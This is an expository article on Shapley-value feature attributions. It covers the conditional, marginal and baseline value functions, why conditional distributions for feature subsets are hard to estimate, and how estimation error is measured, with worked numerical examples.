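# Estimating Conditional Distributions for Feature Subsets, and the Approximations Used in Explanations That Average Features Out

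## Averaging out the features a model is not given

A predictive model takes a list of measurements, called features, and returns a number. For example, a bank's credit model takes an applicant's income, age and existing debts and returns a probability of default. In a small linear model, a reader can see what each feature does from its coefficient, but large ensembles of decision trees and neural networks carry out so many operations that a reader can learn very little from their parameters. One response is feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its contribution to a single prediction. An applicant could learn, for instance, that existing debts raised the estimated risk by eight percentage points and income lowered it by three.

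Many attribution methods compute such scores by removing features and recording how the output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 of these methods and distinguished them by how they remove features, which model behaviour they track, and how they summarise the changes. Removal is the difficult step because most trained models cannot accept an input with a feature missing.

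### Why a feature cannot simply be left out

Let f be the predictive model, M the number of its features and x = (x_1, …, x_M) the input whose prediction needs explaining. The model needs a value for every feature. For example, if f(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2 and x_1 = 4, we can't compute the output without knowing x_2. Deleting the second term doesn't solve this, because it gives the same answer as setting x_2 to 0. If x_2 were a temperature in °C, deleting its term would treat an unknown temperature as 0 °C.

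Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, list three ways around the problem, taken from an earlier method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. One is to mark the feature as unknown and run the model anyway, which only a few kinds of classifier allow, mainly decision trees. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) describes how training can send rows with a missing value left or right at a split, whichever improves accuracy. But the chosen branch reflects why values were missing in the training data. If a hospital skips a test mainly for healthy patients, the branch for missing results leads to predictions for healthy patients, so it is a poor stand-in for a result that exists but that the analyst has hidden.

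Another way is to retrain the model without the feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko did this in earlier work but abandoned it in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010). Retraining is infeasible for a large image network, and it takes a lot of computation for any model when an explanation requires many different sets of missing features. The retrained models may also have learned different patterns, and the bank wants to explain the model it used.

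The remaining option is to keep f as it is, fill in the missing features with many possible values, run the model on each completed row and average the outputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adopted this approach for SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), now one of the most widely used attribution methods. They did so because most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs.

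### The value function and three ways to fill the gap

Let S be the set of features treated as known, and R the remaining features, which are removed. Some papers call S a coalition, a term from game theory. Let x_S be the values of x for the features in S. The value function v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. When S contains every feature, there is nothing to average, so v(S) = f(x). When S is empty, v(∅) is the model's average output over the whole population.

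Covert and colleagues state that any such function should agree with f when all features are known and should not depend on the values of removed features. The second requirement is easy to break by accident. Some image methods "remove" a region by blurring it, but the blurred patch still depends on the original pixels, and a large, smooth object such as a mountain remains visible.

For the sets in between, everything turns on which values go into the gap. The conditional average draws them from their distribution given what is known:

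v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here X is a random row from the data distribution and E is the average over such rows. The result is the model's average output over all rows that match x on the features in S. If only age is known in the credit model and the applicant is 22, the average is taken over the incomes and debts of 22-year-olds. It is an integral of f(x_S, x_R) weighted by the conditional density p(x_R | x_S), with sums in place of integrals for discrete features. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, justify using the mean rather than another summary on the grounds that it has the smallest expected squared error as a guess at f(x) from the known features alone.

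The marginal average ignores the known values when it fills the gap:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Now the 22-year-old gets incomes and debts from applicants of all ages. The method takes a row from the background data (usually a sample of the training set), overwrites the columns in S with the values from x, and runs the model. It repeats this for the other rows and averages the outputs. Because the removed features' values all come from one row, any dependence among them is preserved. Income and debts still match each other, and only their link to age is lost. Many papers call this version interventional. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain that the intervention is on the numbers entering the model, not on the applicant's real income.

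The third choice uses a baseline, one fixed row b of replacement values:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

Using a fixed baseline takes one run of the model per subset. Common baselines are all zeros, the mean of each feature, or gray pixels for an image. The result can depend heavily on the choice of baseline, as Chen and colleagues show with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With an all-zeros baseline, the same model's prediction for the same man gives gender a score of 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if the data code men as 1.

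Averaging the baseline version over baselines drawn from the data gives the marginal average. Conversely, the marginal average reduces to the baseline version when the background data is a single row; if that row is all zeros, as in an example in the documentation of the SHAP software library, "missing" means zero. The conditional and marginal averages are equal when the features are independent of one another, but *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) points out that features in real data typically are not. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, replaced it with the marginal average by assuming independence, and then simplified it to the baseline version for linear models, where averaging the outputs gives the same number as running the model once on the average input. Researchers disagree about whether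 the marginal average is an inferior substitute for the conditional one or the better quantity.

### From one feature at a time to every subset

Given a value function v, the score for feature j that takes the least computation is the change in v when j alone is removed from the full set. Zintgraf and colleagues explain image classifications this way. They slide a small window across the image, average out the pixels under it and record how much the evidence for the class falls. Such methods need only one reduced set per feature or window, so M features need M sets.

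Methods that hide one feature at a time fail when features can stand in for each other. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the logical expression "1 OR 1". If the first value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so the first value seems not to matter. The same is true of the second. Both inputs therefore get a score of zero, although together they are the only reason the result is 1. Detecting the redundancy requires hiding both values at once. With more features, any group of them could be redundant, so in general the calculation has to include every subset.

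The usual way of combining all those subsets into one score per feature comes from Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In Shapley (1967), *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, he describes a player's share as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". With features as the players and v(S) as the worth of a coalition, the Shapley value of feature j is

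φ_j = Σ ( |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The formula is easier to grasp as a procedure. Put the M features in a random order and reveal their values one at a time, noting how much v changes at the moment feature j is revealed. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all M! orders. The factorials count orders: the features in S can come before j in |S|! arrangements, and the remaining ones can follow it in (M − |S| − 1)! arrangements. With three features, the change counts for 1/3 when j comes first, for 1/6 after each of the two other features alone, and for 1/3 when j comes last.

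In any single order, the changes take v from v(∅) to its value on the full set, so they sum to the difference between the two, and so do their averages over all orders. For the conditional and marginal versions, the Shapley values of a prediction therefore sum to f(x) minus the average output. Shapley values also have three other properties: features with the same effect on every subset get the same score, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores. No other rule has all four properties.

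In the "1 OR 1" case, Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat the four possible inputs as equally likely, so v(∅) = 3/4, and v = 1 once either value is known. Whichever value comes first raises v by 1/4 and the other adds nothing, so each value gets 1/8 when averaged over the two orders.

The Shapley rule gives unique scores only for a given value function v. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, stress that different value functions give very different scores for the same prediction, all of which are Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in this kind of explanation.

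Exact calculation is also difficult because M features have 2^M subsets, which is 1,024 for ten features and over a billion for thirty. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten features. Beyond that, software samples subsets or feature orders, which introduces some random error. It still has to compute v(S) for each sampled subset, and the conditional average requires a conditional distribution that is hard to estimate from data.

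### A worked example

The conditional and marginal averages can differ even with only two binary features. In this example, the model f returns 1 when both features are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| x_1 | x_2 | Probability | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Each feature equals 1 in 50% of cases, and the two agree in 80%. The input to explain is x = (1, 0), one of the rarer combinations, with output f(x) = 0.

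Three of the four values of v are the same under both averages. When neither feature is known, v(∅) is the average output, 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. When both are known, v({1,2}) = f(1, 0) = 0. When only x_2 = 0 is known, the output is 0 whatever x_1 is, so v({2}) = 0.

That leaves v({1}), where x_1 = 1 is known and x_2 is not. The output is 1 exactly when x_2 = 1, so v({1}) is the probability that x_2 = 1.

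- Conditional average: among cases with x_1 = 1, which have total probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, the share with x_2 = 1 is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. So v({1}) = 0.8.
- Marginal average: among all cases, x_2 = 1 has probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. So v({1}) = 0.5.

With two features there are two orders, each with weight 1/2. Under the conditional average, revealing feature 1 first takes v from 0.4 to 0.8, a change of +0.4, and revealing feature 2 then takes it from 0.8 to 0, a change of −0.8. In the other order, feature 2 takes v from 0.4 to 0, a change of −0.4, and feature 1 changes nothing. Averaging the two orders, and doing the same with 0.5 in place of 0.8 for the marginal version, gives:

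| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| φ_1 | ½(0.8 − 0.4) + ½(0 − 0) = 0.20 | ½(0.5 − 0.4) + ½(0 − 0) = 0.05 |
| φ_2 | ½(0 − 0.4) + ½(0 − 0.8) = −0.60 | ½(0 − 0.4) + ½(0 − 0.5) = −0.45 |
| Sum | −0.40 | −0.40 |

Both columns sum to f(x) minus the average output, 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, as they must. They divide this total differently because x_1 = 1 is good evidence that x_2 = 1. Under the conditional average, that evidence raises feature 1's score, and feature 2 gets a larger negative score because x_1 = 1 made its actual value, 0, less likely. Removing one feature at a time would have given feature 1 a score of zero under either average, since the output stays at 0 without it.

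The marginal column also comes out of the baseline version. Using each of the four rows in turn as the baseline b gives these Shapley values:

| Baseline b | Probability | φ_1 | φ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Weighting by the probabilities gives feature 1 a value of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and feature 2 a value of 0.4 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.45, which are again the marginal Shapley values. An analyst who used only the baseline (0, 0), a common default, would have reported that neither feature mattered.

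## Why conditional distributions for every feature subset are hard to estimate

In the two-feature example, finding v({1}) took a single division because the table listed the probability of every combination. With real data, an analyst has only a sample of rows and must use it to estimate the probabilities for every subset in the Shapley formula.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, distinguish this problem from the better-known one of adding up exponentially many terms. They propose shortening the sum by scoring groups of features instead of single features. With 50 features in five groups, this reduces the number of terms by a factor of more than 10^13. But if each group has ten features, then for a subset made of two groups, the analyst still has to estimate the joint distribution of 30 features given the other 20.

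### Many distributions, few rows

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that exact conditional Shapley values for M features require 2^M multivariate distributions. With 20 features, there are 1,048,574 subsets besides the full and empty sets, which need no conditional distribution. The distributions also depend on the known values, so they change from one input to another. If all 20 features are binary, each can be 0, 1, or removed, which makes 3^20 cases, or about 3.5 billion.

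Data sets in this field are small by comparison. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, tested estimation methods on five prediction tasks with public data:

| Task | Features | Subsets | Training rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone age, continuous features only | 7 | 128 | 3,133 |
| Abalone age, all features | 8 | 256 | 3,133 |
| Diabetes progression | 10 | 1,024 | 332 |
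| Wine quality | 11 | 2,048 | 1,349 |
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | 14 | 16,384 | 30,000 |

Each row has a value for every feature, so the same row can help estimate the distributions for all the subsets, and a large number of subsets mainly adds computing time. The harder problem is that few rows provide much information about any one distribution.

The most direct estimate of v(S) averages the model's outputs over the rows that match x on every feature in S. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, note that this becomes exact as the number of matching rows goes to infinity. But each additional known feature reduces that number. Suppose there are 10,000 rows and 20 independent binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every known feature then halves the number of matches. Continuous features almost never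 match exactly, so a row can instead count as a match if its value falls in a window around the known value that covers a tenth of the feature's range. If the features are independent and their values are spread evenly over the range, each known feature then leaves about a tenth of the matches.

| Known features | Expected matches, binary | Expected matches, continuous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
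| 2 | 2,500 | 100 |
| 4 | 625 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 0.000001 |
| 14 | 0.6 | 0.0000000001 |

With ten binary features known, about ten rows remain. If the model's outputs for such rows have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard error of about 0.09, or nine percentage points in the credit example. With 14 features known, there is a 54% chance that no row matches.

These large subsets affect the result. In a random order of 20 features, feature j is equally likely to be in any position, so at least 14 other features come before it in 30% of orders. In those orders, its score depends on values of v for which the analyst expects fewer than one matching row.

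Independent, evenly spread features give the fewest matches on average. When features depend on each other, rows concentrate in fewer combinations, so a typical input has more matches than the table shows, although an unusual one may have fewer. Exact matching sometimes works. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) used it to explain a model that predicted whether people had ever taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs. They say this was possible only because the data had few features, all of them binary.

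With continuous features, exact matching fails in a more misleading way. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) points out that treating the observed rows as the whole distribution often gives plausible combinations a probability of zero, even in large samples. Suppose x is a training row that shares no feature value with any other row. Any single feature then identifies the row, so v(S) = f(x) for every non-empty S. The first feature in each ordering gets the entire difference between f(x) and the average output, and the others get nothing. Each feature comes first equally often, so all M features receive the same score, including any that the model ignores. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) reports this result in an experiment where a third feature got as much credit as the first two.

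### Loosening the match

The obvious remedy is to accept rows that are similar to x on the known features. Aas and colleagues describe choosing how similar the rows must be as a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging estimates from many samples, and variance is how much those estimates vary from sample to sample.

A case with one known feature shows both. Let x_1 and x_2 be normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8, let the model be f(x) = x_2, and let the input have x_1 = 2. The true v({1}) is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The analyst estimates it from 1,000 rows with a weighted average, where the weights follow a bell curve centered at x_1 = 2 with standard deviation σ. As the number of rows grows, this estimate approaches 1.6 / (1 + σ²).

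| Width σ | Average estimate | Bias | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.60 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 1.54 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | −0.32 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | −1.60 | 0.03 | 1.60 |

(Random error is a standard deviation, and total error is the root of the mean squared error.)

The narrowest match has almost no bias, but only about ten rows carry most of its weight. At σ = 0.5 the random error is small, but the estimate is too low because most of the rows added by the wider match have x_1 below 2. In the last line the match accepts every row with equal weight, so the estimate ignores x_1 and equals the marginal average.

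The best width depends on how strongly the features depend on each other. With a correlation of 0, the true v({1}) would be 0 and no width would introduce bias, so the widest match would be best. When the dependence is strong, a narrow match is better. The best width also depends on the input. At x_1 = 0, the centre of the data, the bias disappears and many more rows lie nearby.

As the number of known features grows, soon no window is both narrow enough to be useful and wide enough to keep enough rows. Suppose an analyst wants to keep 100 of 10,000 rows, again with independent features spread evenly over their ranges. The window must cover 1% of the range with one known feature, and 10% of each range with two, 32% with four and 63% with ten. A window that wide hardly conditions on anything. With ten known features and windows covering a tenth of each range, the analyst would need 10^12 rows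 to get 100 matches.

Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. Aas and colleagues note that very few papers attempt to estimate a distribution conditional on more than three features. In their experiments, matching worked very well when a few features were known, but did worse than fitted normal distributions when more were known. Chen and colleagues write that the more elaborate estimators do not fully solve the problem either.

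### Modelling the features instead

An analyst needs far fewer rows if they assume a shape for the whole joint distribution. A multivariate normal distribution for 20 features has 20 means and 210 variances and covariances. Ten thousand rows are plenty for estimating these 230 numbers, and a formula then gives the conditional distribution for every subset. However, the distributions of real features often have other shapes.

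Many features are skewed, like the 28 bank-account features Aas and colleagues analysed in a mortgage data set. If incomes have a mean of $40,000 and a standard deviation of $30,000, a fitted normal distribution makes about 9% of them negative. Other features have more than one peak. Suppose half the rows lie around (−3, −3) and half around (3, 3), with a standard deviation of 1 for each feature and no correlation within either cluster. A row with x_1 = 1 almost certainly belongs to the upper cluster, so the true average of x_2 given x_1 = 1 is 2.99. A normal distribution with the same means, variances and correlation gives 0.9, which lies between the clusters. In simulations with two clusters, Aas and colleagues found that matching beat the normal fits, especially when the clusters were far apart.

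Categorical features such as occupation add a different problem because their values have no natural order or distance between them. Olsen and colleagues say that no multivariate distribution applies directly to a mix of continuous and categorical features. Analysts can recode categories as numbers, for instance with one 0/1 column per category, but this adds many columns. The Adult data in the table above come from a US census and have eight categorical features, including education with 16 levels, occupation with 14 and native country with 41. Recoding them this way takes 98 columns. The eight features allow about 27 million combinations of categories, but the data cover only 30,162 people.

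The model being explained does not fill these gaps. Training adjusts f so that f(x) comes close to the outcome for a given x, but in general f does not contain information about how often each x occurs or which incomes go with which ages. Decision trees are a partial exception, because software can store how many training rows reached each branch. In the two-feature example, if all four combinations had a probability of 1/4, f would be the same function, but v({1}) would be 0.5 instead of 0.8. Nobody could tell from f alone which value is right. Kumar and colleagues therefore see it as a drawback that the conditional average requires modelling relationships in the data that f does not necessarily capture. However, as Olsen and colleagues point out, a team can fit a model of the features once and reuse it for every predictive model built on the same data.

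Some methods avoid a joint distribution and fit a separate model for each subset, but the separate fits can contradict each other. Suppose x_1 and x_2 are binary, and one fit gives x_2 = 1 a probability of 0.8 when x_1 = 1 and 0.2 when x_1 = 0. The odds of x_2 = 1 are then 4 and 1/4, a ratio of 16. If both fits came from the same joint distribution, this ratio would be the same whichever feature is known. But if a second fit gives x_1 = 1 a probability of 0.7 when x_2 = 1 and 0.3 when x_2 = 0, its ratio is about 5.4. No joint distribution is compatible with both fits, so at least one is wrong.

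Such contradictions can affect the scores. Suppose that f ignores feature 3 and that feature 3 is independent of the other features. Then v({1}) and v({1, 3}) should be equal. If two separate fits give estimates of 0.80 and 0.77, the Shapley formula attributes the difference of −0.03 to feature 3. Adding up the scores doesn't reveal the error, because they sum to f(x) minus the average output regardless of the values for subsets between the empty set and the full set.

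Consistent estimates can still be inaccurate. In the two-cluster example, the normal distribution gives conditionals that are consistent with one another but badly wrong. Olsen and Christensen conclude from the earlier comparison by Olsen and colleagues that fitting a separate regression for each subset worked better than fitting a single regression for all subsets. Several separate errors may well do less damage than one wrong assumption about the whole distribution.

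### Measuring the error on simulated data

Researchers cannot directly measure which method estimates the conditional Shapley values of real predictions with the least error, because the true values depend on the unknown distribution of the features. Predictive models are easier to evaluate, since their predictions can be compared with the outcomes once they are known.

One solution is to simulate the data. Olsen and colleagues drew eight features from a multivariate normal distribution, with correlations between neighbouring features that ranged from 0 to 0.9 across experiments. They computed outcomes from formulas they chose, trained a predictive model on 1,000 rows and explained its predictions for 250 others. Because they knew the distribution, they could draw removed features from the exact conditional distributions and compute the true Shapley values to any precision by taking enough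 draws, such as 10,000 per subset. These are the true values for the trained model f, so it does not matter how well f predicts the outcome.

The mean absolute error, or MAE, compares the estimates φ̂ with the true values φ over N test cases and M features:

MAE = (1/N) Σ_i (1/M) Σ_j | φ_j(x_i) − φ̂_j(x_i) |

In the two-feature example, the marginal and conditional Shapley values differ by 0.15 for both features, so estimating the conditional values with the marginal average gives an MAE of 0.15 for that input.

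MAE is in the units of the model's output, so a value of 0.15 may be large for one model and negligible for another. Aas and colleagues therefore also report a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of a method's MAE to that of the marginal average. The score is 1 for a perfect method, 0 for one that only matches the marginal average, and negative for one that does worse. Olsen and colleagues warn against comparing MAE across training sets of different sizes, because each training set produces a different f.

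A bigger weakness is that the ranking depends on the simulated distribution. Methods that assume normal features did best on the normal data. When Olsen and colleagues repeated the experiments with a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution, the method that assumed normal features became less accurate, and the method that assumed the new distribution ranked first. A low MAE in a simulation is good evidence of accuracy on real data only if the real features have a similar distribution, and the analyst usually doesn't know whether they do.

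### Measuring the error on real data

Frye and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no true values. It compares the estimate v̂(S, x), made from the known features, with the model's output for the complete row:

MSE_v = average over subsets S and test cases x_i of ( f(x_i) − v̂(S, x_i) )²

An estimate of v(S) can be judged by how close it is to f(x), even though v(S) should differ from f(x) when features are missing. The true v(S) is the guess at f(x) with the smallest expected squared error, so a better estimate of v(S) is also a better guess at f(x).

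The proof takes a few lines. Fix a subset S, write v for the true conditional average, and split the gap into two parts:

f(X) − v̂ = ( f(X) − v ) + ( v − v̂ )

Squaring and averaging over X gives

E( f(X) − v̂ )² = E( f(X) − v )² + E( v − v̂ )² + 2 E[ ( f(X) − v )( v − v̂ ) ]

Now consider only rows with the same known values. Both v and v̂ depend only on those values, so v − v̂ is constant across these rows. The average of f(X) − v over them is zero, because v is by definition the average of f(X) there. The product therefore averages to zero for every set of known values, and the last term disappears. This leaves

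E( f(X) − v̂ )² = E( f(X) − v )² + E( v − v̂ )²

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) contains this decomposition. The first term on the right is the variation in the model's output that the known features cannot explain. It depends on f, the data and S, and is the same for every method. The second term is the squared error of the estimate. The decomposition has the same form after averaging over subsets, so the expected MSE_v is a constant shared by all methods plus the mean squared error of v̂.

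In the two-feature example every part can be calculated. The subsets {1} and {2} give the same numbers by symmetry, so one line covers both:

| Estimate of v(S) | Shared constant | Squared error | Expected MSE_v |
|---|---|---|---|
| True conditional average | 0.080 | 0 | 0.080 |
| Marginal average | 0.080 | 0.045 | 0.125 |
| Average output, 0.4, for every subset | 0.080 | 0.160 | 0.240 |

Even the perfect method scores 0.08. The difference between two methods' scores equals the difference between their squared errors, but a score of 0.125 alone could come from a poor method or from a perfect one on data where the known features are weak predictors of the output. Ratios of scores also mislead. In the drug data, Frye and colleagues used exact matching to get the best achievable score, 0.0436. The marginal average scored 0.0634 and a regression method 0.0441, a ratio of about 1.4. Subtracting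 the best achievable score leaves errors of 0.0198 and 0.0005, so the marginal average's error is roughly 40 times as large. On most real data, this subtraction is impossible because the best achievable score is unknown.

Published scores also differ in how the subsets are weighted. Frye and colleagues use the Shapley weights, which count each subset size equally, whereas Olsen and colleagues count each subset equally, apart from the empty and full sets. With ten features, the second weighting puts about two-thirds of the weight on subsets of four to six known features, compared with 30% under the Shapley weights. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

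The proof also assumes that v̂ uses only the known features. A method that used the complete row could return f(x) for every subset and get an MSE_v of zero, which is better than the true v(S). This can happen by accident if the test rows are also in the background data. With exact matching on continuous features, each test row would then match only itself, and MSE_v would be zero for a method that gives every feature the same score. The test rows therefore have to be separate from the background data.

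Random sampling also changes the score. Many methods estimate v(S) by drawing K sets of values for the removed features and averaging the outputs, and the variance of that average adds to MSE_v. If the draws come from the exact conditional distribution, the variance of each output averages to the shared constant C, so the expected score is C(1 + 1/K). In the example, a perfect sampler with ten draws would score 0.088 instead of 0.080. With the 250 draws that Olsen and colleagues used in their simulations, the increase is only 0.4%. More draws can reduce this error in v̂, but they cannot correct a wrong distribution.

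The decomposition holds for expected scores, which can be estimated only roughly from a small test set. Olsen and colleagues used 110 test rows for the diabetes data and, because of memory limits, 162 for the Adult data. Very small gaps between methods could depend on which rows happened to be in the test set.

### From an average score to a single explanation

An applicant who receives an explanation cares about the error in their own Shapley values, but MSE_v measures the error in v(S). The two can differ because errors in v(S) may cancel in the Shapley formula. Suppose there are eight features and v̂ is 0.1 too high for every subset except the empty and full sets, where it is exact. A feature's contribution is then 0.1 too high when it comes first in an ordering and 0.1 too low when it comes last. Each feature comes first as often as it comes last, so all the Shapley values are correct.

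Now suppose that v̂ is 0.1 too high for subsets that contain feature j and 0.1 too low for those that do not, again except for the empty and full sets. Every squared error is still 0.01, so the expected MSE_v is unchanged. But feature j's change is now 0.1 too high in the first and last positions and 0.2 too high in the six positions between them, so its Shapley value is too high by 0.175.

In practice, MAE and MSE_v have mostly agreed. Olsen and colleagues computed both in their simulations and found that they were roughly linearly related and gave very similar, though not identical, rankings of the methods. This supports using MSE_v to choose a method for real data. Olsen and Christensen still used MAE for simulated data and MSE_v for real data in 2026. However, the agreement is between averages over many test cases.

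Olsen (2023), in *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations*, examined the errors case by case in one of the same simulations. The test cases furthest from the centre of the training data had large errors under every method. Methods that assumed the correct distribution had smaller errors on these cases, but the errors were still larger than for cases near the centre. Olsen attributes this to having too few training rows in the outer regions to learn how the features depend on each other. For a bank, explanations would therefore be least reliable for applicants with unusual combinations of income, age and debt, even if the method scores well on average.

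Predictions far from the average output tend to have larger absolute errors partly because their Shapley values, which sum to the difference between the prediction and that average, tend to be larger. Relative to the size of the Shapley values, the errors can be worse for predictions near the average. Dividing each error by the difference between the prediction and the average doesn't give a usable measure, because the result goes to infinity as the prediction approaches the average. Olsen also plotted the true and estimated values for three test cases and found that most methods picked out the truly influential features. He concludes that people who use the values in further analysis should check where the case lies in the training data, while those who only want a rough ranking of features can be less careful.

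## The independence assumption and the error it brings

Most software for Shapley values computes the marginal average instead of estimating conditional distributions. The marginal average equals the conditional average if the removed features are independent of the known ones. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, suggest that most implementations do this because modelling dependence for arbitrary subsets is demanding.

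The independence assumption lets each estimate use far more data. In the earlier example with 10,000 rows and 20 binary features, only about ten rows match an input on ten known features. By assuming independence, the analyst can use all 10,000 rows for every subset and every input, which lowers the standard error of v(S) from about 0.09 to 0.003. But if the features depend on each other, the estimate has a bias that more rows can't reduce.

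### What the assumption requires

For a single subset S, the assumption is

p(x_R | x_S) = p(x_R)

If S contains only age, the independence assumption means that an applicant's age carries no information about their income and debts. Income and debts may still depend on each other, since both are removed.

However, the Shapley formula uses every subset, including the one where income is known and debts are removed. Taken together, the requirements rule out all dependence. With S = {1}, feature 1 is independent of all the others jointly, so

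p(x_1, …, x_M) = p(x_1) p(x_2, …, x_M)

With S = {2}, feature 2 is independent of all the others, and therefore of features 3 to M, so the last factor splits into p(x_2) p(x_3, …, x_M). Continuing in this way up to feature M − 1 gives

p(x_1, …, x_M) = p(x_1) p(x_2) ⋯ p(x_M)

which is the definition of mutual independence. Conversely, if the joint distribution has this form, the assumption holds for every subset.

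Features that are independent in pairs can still be dependent as a group, so pairwise checks are not enough to establish the independence assumption. Let x_1 and x_2 be independent fair coin flips, and let x_3 equal 1 exactly when the two flips differ. Any two of these features are independent, but together they determine the third. If the model is f(x) = x_3 and the input is (1, 0, 1), the conditional average for S = {1, 2} is 1, while the marginal average is 0.5.

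Uncorrelated features can still be dependent. If x_1 is standard normal and x_2 = x_1², their correlation is zero even though x_1 determines x_2. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) states that the two averages produce the same results when features are uncorrelated. This is true for jointly normal features, but not in general.

Some scores are correct even without full independence. Jullum and colleagues show that if feature j is independent of all the others and enters the model as a separate term f_j(x_j), its conditional Shapley value is f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)], however strongly the other features depend on each other. The marginal average gives the same value.

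Real data can show a similar pattern. In the mortgage data, Aas and colleagues compared scores from the marginal average with scores from a method that estimates conditional distributions. The two sets of scores agreed closely for the relative variability of a customer's savings balance, which was almost independent of the other features, but were very different for the highest checking account balance, which depended strongly on many other features.

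### Whole rows, separate draws and the mean

The statement that a method assumes independence can refer to three different calculations. One is the marginal average, which takes the values for the removed features from whole background rows and so keeps those features' dependence on each other.

Another calculation draws each removed feature separately, so income may come from one person and debts from another. This also assumes that the removed features are independent of each other, and it produces more combinations that don't occur in reality.

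The cheapest calculation inserts the mean of each removed feature and runs the model once:

v(S) = f(x_S, E[X_R])

Whether these shortcuts reproduce the marginal average depends on the model. Drawing each removed feature separately reproduces it for any additive model, which is a sum of terms that each use one feature, because the average of a sum is the sum of its terms' averages. Replacing each removed feature with its mean reproduces it for any linear model, even if the removed features are strongly dependent.

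An example with three standard normal features shows the differences. Each pair has a correlation of 0.8, x_1 = 2 is known, and the other two features are removed.

| Model f | Conditional average | Whole rows | Separate draws | Mean inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_2 + x_3 | 3.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x_2² + x_3² | 5.84 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x_2 × x_3 | 2.72 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| (x_2 + x_3)² | 11.28 | 3.6 | 2 | 0 |

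For the linear model in the top line, all three shortcuts agree but differ from the conditional average, because x_1 = 2 makes high values of x_2 and x_3 likely. With squares, inserting the mean also fails, since the square of the average is 0 while the average square is 1. For the product, sampling whole rows gives 0.8 because high values of x_2 tend to occur with high values of x_3, and drawing the two features separately removes this link. The model in the last line has both squares and a product, and all four answers differ.

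If the features are mutually independent, the marginal average equals the conditional target for any model. Drawing the features separately is also exact, but inserting the mean is exact only for suitable models. A linear model is suitable. A product of different features is also suitable, because the average of a product of independent features is the product of their averages.

### How the assumption entered the field

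In their 2010 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko averaged the model's output over all combinations of feature values, giving each combination the same weight because they were equally interested in the contribution of every feature value. This ignores both how common each value is and how the features depend on each other. Suppose that incomes in the credit data range from zero to $1 million and average $40,000, and that the model lowers the estimated risk as income rises. An applicant who earns $60,000 is above the average, so their income should lower the risk. With equal weight on every income up to $1 million, the average becomes $500,000, and the same income appears to raise the risk.

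The later paper *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) defines v(S), the prediction for a feature subset S, as the expected output given the values of the features in S. To make the calculation feasible, it then assumes that the features are independent, so that v(S) can be estimated by taking random rows and overwriting the features in S with their known values.

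The algorithm in that paper estimates the score for feature j by repeating these steps:

1. Choose a random order of the features and a random row w.
2. Build an input that takes its values from x for feature j and every feature before it in the order, and from w for the rest.
3. Build a second input that is identical except that feature j also comes from w.
4. Run the model on both inputs and record the difference.

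The score is the average difference. If w is a row from the data set, the algorithm uses whole rows to estimate the marginal Shapley value, even though its derivation assumed that all features are independent.

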